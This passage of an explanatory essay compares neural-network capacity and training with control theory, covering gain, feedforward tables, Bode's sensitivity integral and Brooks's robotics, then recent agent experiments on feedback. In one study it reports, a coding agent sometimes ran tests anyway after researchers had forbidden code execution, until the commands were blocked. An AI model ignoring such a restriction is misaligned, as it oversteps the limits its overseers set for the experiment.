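Gain is also a single number that determines how a controller responds to a given error, whereas networks with the same number of parameters may have nothing else in common. Even the amount of capacity is hard to reduce to one number, because its arrangement matters. Beckmann and colleagues found the clearest representations of the intersections in layers 27 to 40 of the narrower taxi networks, compared with layers 11 to 18 of the wide one. They suggest that the narrow networks spread the computation over more layers to make up for being narrow.

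The large taxi network contains something like an adjustable gain. One direction in its activations at layer 16 controls how directly it heads for the goal. By changing the strength of this signal, Beckmann and colleagues could move the network's behaviour anywhere between a random walk and something close to the shortest path. The signal's strength scales the reaction to an error, namely the remaining distance and direction to the goal, and is unrelated to how many parameters the network has.

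Too much gain makes a loop with a delay unstable, but a single pass through a network can't become unstable in this way because its output isn't fed back. Extra capacity often helps, as it did for the image classifiers with controlled sensitivity, and the law of robustness gives one possible reason. It doesn't always help. In the modular division experiments, larger networks memorized first and generalized later, though this delay is a much milder problem than an oscillation that grows without limit.

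### Closer counterparts in control

Memorization is more like a *feedforward table* than like gain. The table stores an action for each condition and applies it without measuring the result. Suppose the disturbance is sin t and the table stores one action for each of several equal intervals in a cycle. It needs 63 entries to keep the correction within 0.05 of the disturbance. If the disturbance also includes a second wave of the same size but with its own timing, a table with an entry for every combination needs 3,969 entries to keep each part equally accurate.

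Two separate tables whose outputs are added need only 126 entries. This is closer to a bag of heuristics, because each table handles one part of the problem. The saving depends on the disturbance being a sum of independent parts, much as the rules for last digits and approximate size work because an arithmetic sum has both properties. The feedforward table also fails under distribution shift, because its wrong entries are not corrected.

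*Gain scheduling* resembles a bag of heuristics in another way. An aircraft's controller may use different gains at different speeds and altitudes, and it must measure those conditions to select the right one. If the speed reading is wrong, the controller applies a gain suited to a different speed. The random-walk taxi network failed in much the same way when interference led it to apply a correct map to the wrong intersection.

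The comparison is weaker in two other respects. Every setting in a gain schedule acts on a measured error, whereas a heuristic in a network usually doesn't. A schedule also selects one setting or blends a few neighbouring ones, but the neurons in Llama3-8B add up evidence from dozens of overlapping rules.

As a quantity, capacity corresponds most closely to the number of oscillators in a generic internal model, which a designer increases as the tolerance shrinks. Adding oscillators reduces the error without raising the gain, much as extra parameters can make a network more accurate without making it more sensitive. But the regulators with oscillators of the wrong frequency stopped improving however many they had. Similarly, the larger taxi networks trained on shortest paths did no better on detours than the smaller ones.

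But this counterpart is itself an internal model, which undermines the original comparison. If capacity resembles a growing set of oscillators, it belongs with the controllers that contain models, and the useful distinction is between generic and specific models. The regulator also differs from a trained network in that the measured error keeps adjusting the size and timing of its waves while it runs, whereas a network's parameters are usually fixed after training.

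### Training as the feedback loop

Training has an error signal, so the comparison with control may fit the training of a network better than its use. The *learning rate* η sets how far each training step moves the parameters in response to the error, so it is the obvious counterpart of gain.

In a network with one parameter, suppose the training error is ½he², where e is the parameter's distance from its best value and h measures how steeply the error rises. Each training step multiplies e by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If h is 10, a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the best value in one step. At 0.15, the parameter overshoots by half the remaining distance each time but still settles. At 0.2, it jumps back and forth forever, and above 0.2 the jumps grow. As in the control loop, a correction that is too strong causes instability.

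Each step uses only a sample of the data, so the measured slope contains a random error. If that error has variance σ², the parameter keeps fluctuating around its best value with variance ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). For small learning rates, this variance is proportional to η, just as the noise in the high-gain loop grew in proportion to k.

Training is more like an integrator than a proportional controller, though. A parameter is the sum of all past corrections and keeps its value when the error reaches zero, so a trained network still works after training stops. The proportional heater, by contrast, switches off when its error signal disappears. An integrator removes constant errors but lags behind a steady drift. If the best value moves by v per step, the parameter eventually trails it by v/(ηh).

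In this comparison, capacity is closer to actuator strength than to gain. A network that is too small can't represent the right function at any learning rate, just as a 3-kilowatt heater can't replace 4 kilowatts of lost heat. The match is imperfect because limited capacity begins to slow memorization long before the network reaches its limit.

This version also explains why training often doesn't remove shortcuts. A feedback loop corrects only the errors it measures. Self-play seldom penalized KataGo for misjudging a ring of stones, and training data made up of shortest paths contains no detours, so training on it can't correct errors in handling them.

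### Bode's integral

A law of control theory limits what feedback can achieve with any controller. It concerns a loop's *sensitivity* S at each frequency, which is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the disturbance's effect, and 2 means that feedback doubles it.

In the 1940s Hendrik Bode showed that for many loops

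∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. Wherever S is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so it has to be above 1 somewhere else. Halving the effect of disturbances over one range of frequencies, for example, costs as much as doubling it over another range of the same width.

The result holds only if the loop is linear, is stable both with and without feedback, and has a gain that falls off fast enough at high frequencies. Chen's *2 principles of feedback design* gives the last condition as a relative degree of at least 2, which roughly means that the loop gain falls at least as fast as 1/ω². If the relative degree is 1, the integral is a negative number that depends on the gain. The simple loop with k = 15 and no delay has relative degree 1. Its integral is −15π/2, and it reduces disturbances at every frequency.

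That loop is unrealistic, and adding a delay brings the total back to zero. With a delay of 0.05 seconds and a gain of 15, the sensitivity to a constant disturbance is 0.063, but feedback makes disturbances at about four cycles per second 2.1 times as large. Raising the gain to 25 lowers the sensitivity to a constant disturbance to 0.038 but raises the amplification to 5.2 times.

Stein (2003), in an article based on a 1989 lecture, describes the integral as a conservation law. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move it around but never get rid of it. Stein argues that the dirt can't be spread unnoticeably thinly over very high frequencies, because that would require precise control of the loop there, and no physical system behaves predictably beyond some limit, which he calls the *available bandwidth*. All the improvement and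 nearly all the worsening that offsets it have to fit below that limit.

If the plant is unstable on its own, the total is greater than zero. For a stick balanced on a hand, the total grows as the stick gets shorter, because a short stick falls faster. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about two cycles per second. Spreading the total evenly over that range gives a sensitivity of about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.8 for a 25-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. At such high values even a small imperfection makes the loop unstable, which is why nobody can balance a pencil on a fingertip for long.

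The law also helps explain why an internal model is useful. An oscillator reduces the sensitivity to zero at one frequency but affects only a narrow range around it, so the resulting increase in sensitivity at other frequencies can be small. High gain over a wide range uses up much more of the available bandwidth.

### Whether networks obey a similar law

No one seems to have proved an equivalent conservation law for trained networks. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers is only superficially similar, because some datasets allow a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

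A network's predicted probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one next word lowers the combined probability of the others. This conservation law doesn't limit performance, because it doesn't stop a network from giving the right word a high probability every time.

The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning are a closer match to Bode's integral. Suppose a task has four possible inputs, each labeled yes or no, and a network has seen three of the labels. Over all possible tasks, the fourth label is yes exactly as often as no, so every method of guessing it is right half the time. Any method that does better on some tasks must do worse on others. This is a conservation law, but it applies to an average over all possible tasks, most of which are pure noise. A network can therefore do well on every task people care about and do badly only on tasks that never arise. Bode's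 integral applies to each individual loop that meets its conditions, so a controller can't shift its losses to other loops in the same way.

Bode's integral does apply to a network that works as the controller in a feedback loop, at least for small disturbances, where the loop is nearly linear. Extra capacity may give the network more control over which frequencies are amplified, but a loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must still amplify them at others.

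### The world as its own model

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for feedback over stored knowledge because the world is its own best model. A stored model is built from imperfect measurements and goes out of date when something moves, but a robot can look at the world again whenever it needs to know something. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that connected sensors to motors without a central map.

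For example, the high-gain heater needs no weather forecast, because the thermometer already registers the weather's effect on the room.

It is less clear how much representation Brooks meant to exclude. A later history, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his remark that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. Other passages it quotes address a narrower target, the objective model that traditional AI expected, in which every object has its own entry and the system tracks each one over time.

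Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to this debate. Their agent observes the complete state of its environment before every action, so it has all the feedback Brooks's argument calls for, yet the theorem implies that it must still have a world model. This doesn't contradict the narrower version of his argument, because the model need not be a separate map. The theorem also doesn't cover agents with only immediate goals, which are the closest to Brooks's simple behaviours.

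Feedback also has to arrive while the mistake can still be corrected. A robot can feel its way around a chair after bumping into it, but can't undo a fall down the stairs. KataGo observed every move its adversary made, but its estimate of its chances of winning usually fell too late for it to save its ring of stones.

### Experiments on feedback and prediction

Brooks focused on robots, but *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, proposed that operating systems and databases are real environments for agents too. Many language-model agents now work in such environments, where they issue commands and use the output to choose what to do next.

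Models don't predict responses well enough to act without reading them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared a model's explicit predictions of what a computer terminal would return with the actual output. Training the model to predict environments raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. If errors were independent, even the trained model would get ten predictions in a row right only about 9% of the time. Reading each response stops these errors from accumulating.

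In robotics, *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) used live observations to correct a world model's later predictions without changing its parameters. In the best case reported, this reduced prediction error under distribution shift by 76.4%, about as much as a gain of 3 would reduce the error from a constant disturbance in the simple loop. Feedback supplements a model here, which is a smaller role than Brooks gave it.

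In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict what it would observe next in a simulated household, then had it carry out tasks such as heating an apple. One version learned from the true observations, another learned from real observations from other moments, and a third received random rewards.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
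|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Learning from the wrong observations halved prediction accuracy but lowered single-attempt success by less than three points. When the agents had to write their own actions instead of choosing from a list, the version with the true observations did worse, solving 9.0% of tasks compared with 14.5%. Part of the benefit of training seems to have come from changes in behaviour that didn't depend on correct predictions. With the list, for example, the share of steps that repeated an earlier cycle fell from 25% to 2–3%.

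One would expect this if feedback made up for poor predictions, since every agent saw the real result of each action. But the experiment never removed that feedback, so it can't show how much the feedback contributed. The model trained on mismatched observations may also have kept some correct expectations that it used to choose actions but did not express when asked for a prediction.

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) restricted feedback by varying how freely three coding agents could run code while fixing 200 real software bugs. For two commercial agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, forbidding code execution lowered the share of bugs fixed by an average of only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran tests anyway, but when the researchers blocked the commands on one set of 100 bugs, it fixed 63%, compared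 with 67% with free access. Differences of several points could easily go undetected in samples of this size.

The agents could still read the code, and more than half of their attempts needed only one edit. Stored knowledge of how programs behave apparently replaced most of the feedback, the reverse of what Brooks proposed. The bugs are public, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in training, although the patches with and without execution usually differed.

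The quality of the tests may be another reason for the small effect. Of the commercial agents' failures, 81% to 100% had passed the tests that the agents chose to run and failed only the official ones. Some official tests may be at fault, but in most of these cases the agent's own tests probably showed zero error when there was an error. More gain doesn't correct for a faulty sensor. If a thermometer reads one degree too high, a controller with very high gain holds the room almost exactly one degree too cold.

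*ExecCritic* (2026) separates the quality of tests from a repair agent's ability to use them. Without feedback, its trained repair agent fixed 68.3% of the bugs in a standard benchmark. When the agent revised its work using tests from a model trained to write them, it fixed 72.6%, and with ideal tests it fixed 77.6%. The reported differences imply that tests from the untrained version of the test-writing model lowered the rate to 64.6%, which is worse than with no feedback.

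Accurate feedback may also leave out the error that matters. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents in a simulated physical environment received feedback on whether each action had worked, but not on whether they had completed the task. For some models, this feedback reduced blocked-path errors by 40% to 60%, and they finished and reported more tasks. Six other models still had trouble recognising when to stop and report, even where their individual actions improved.
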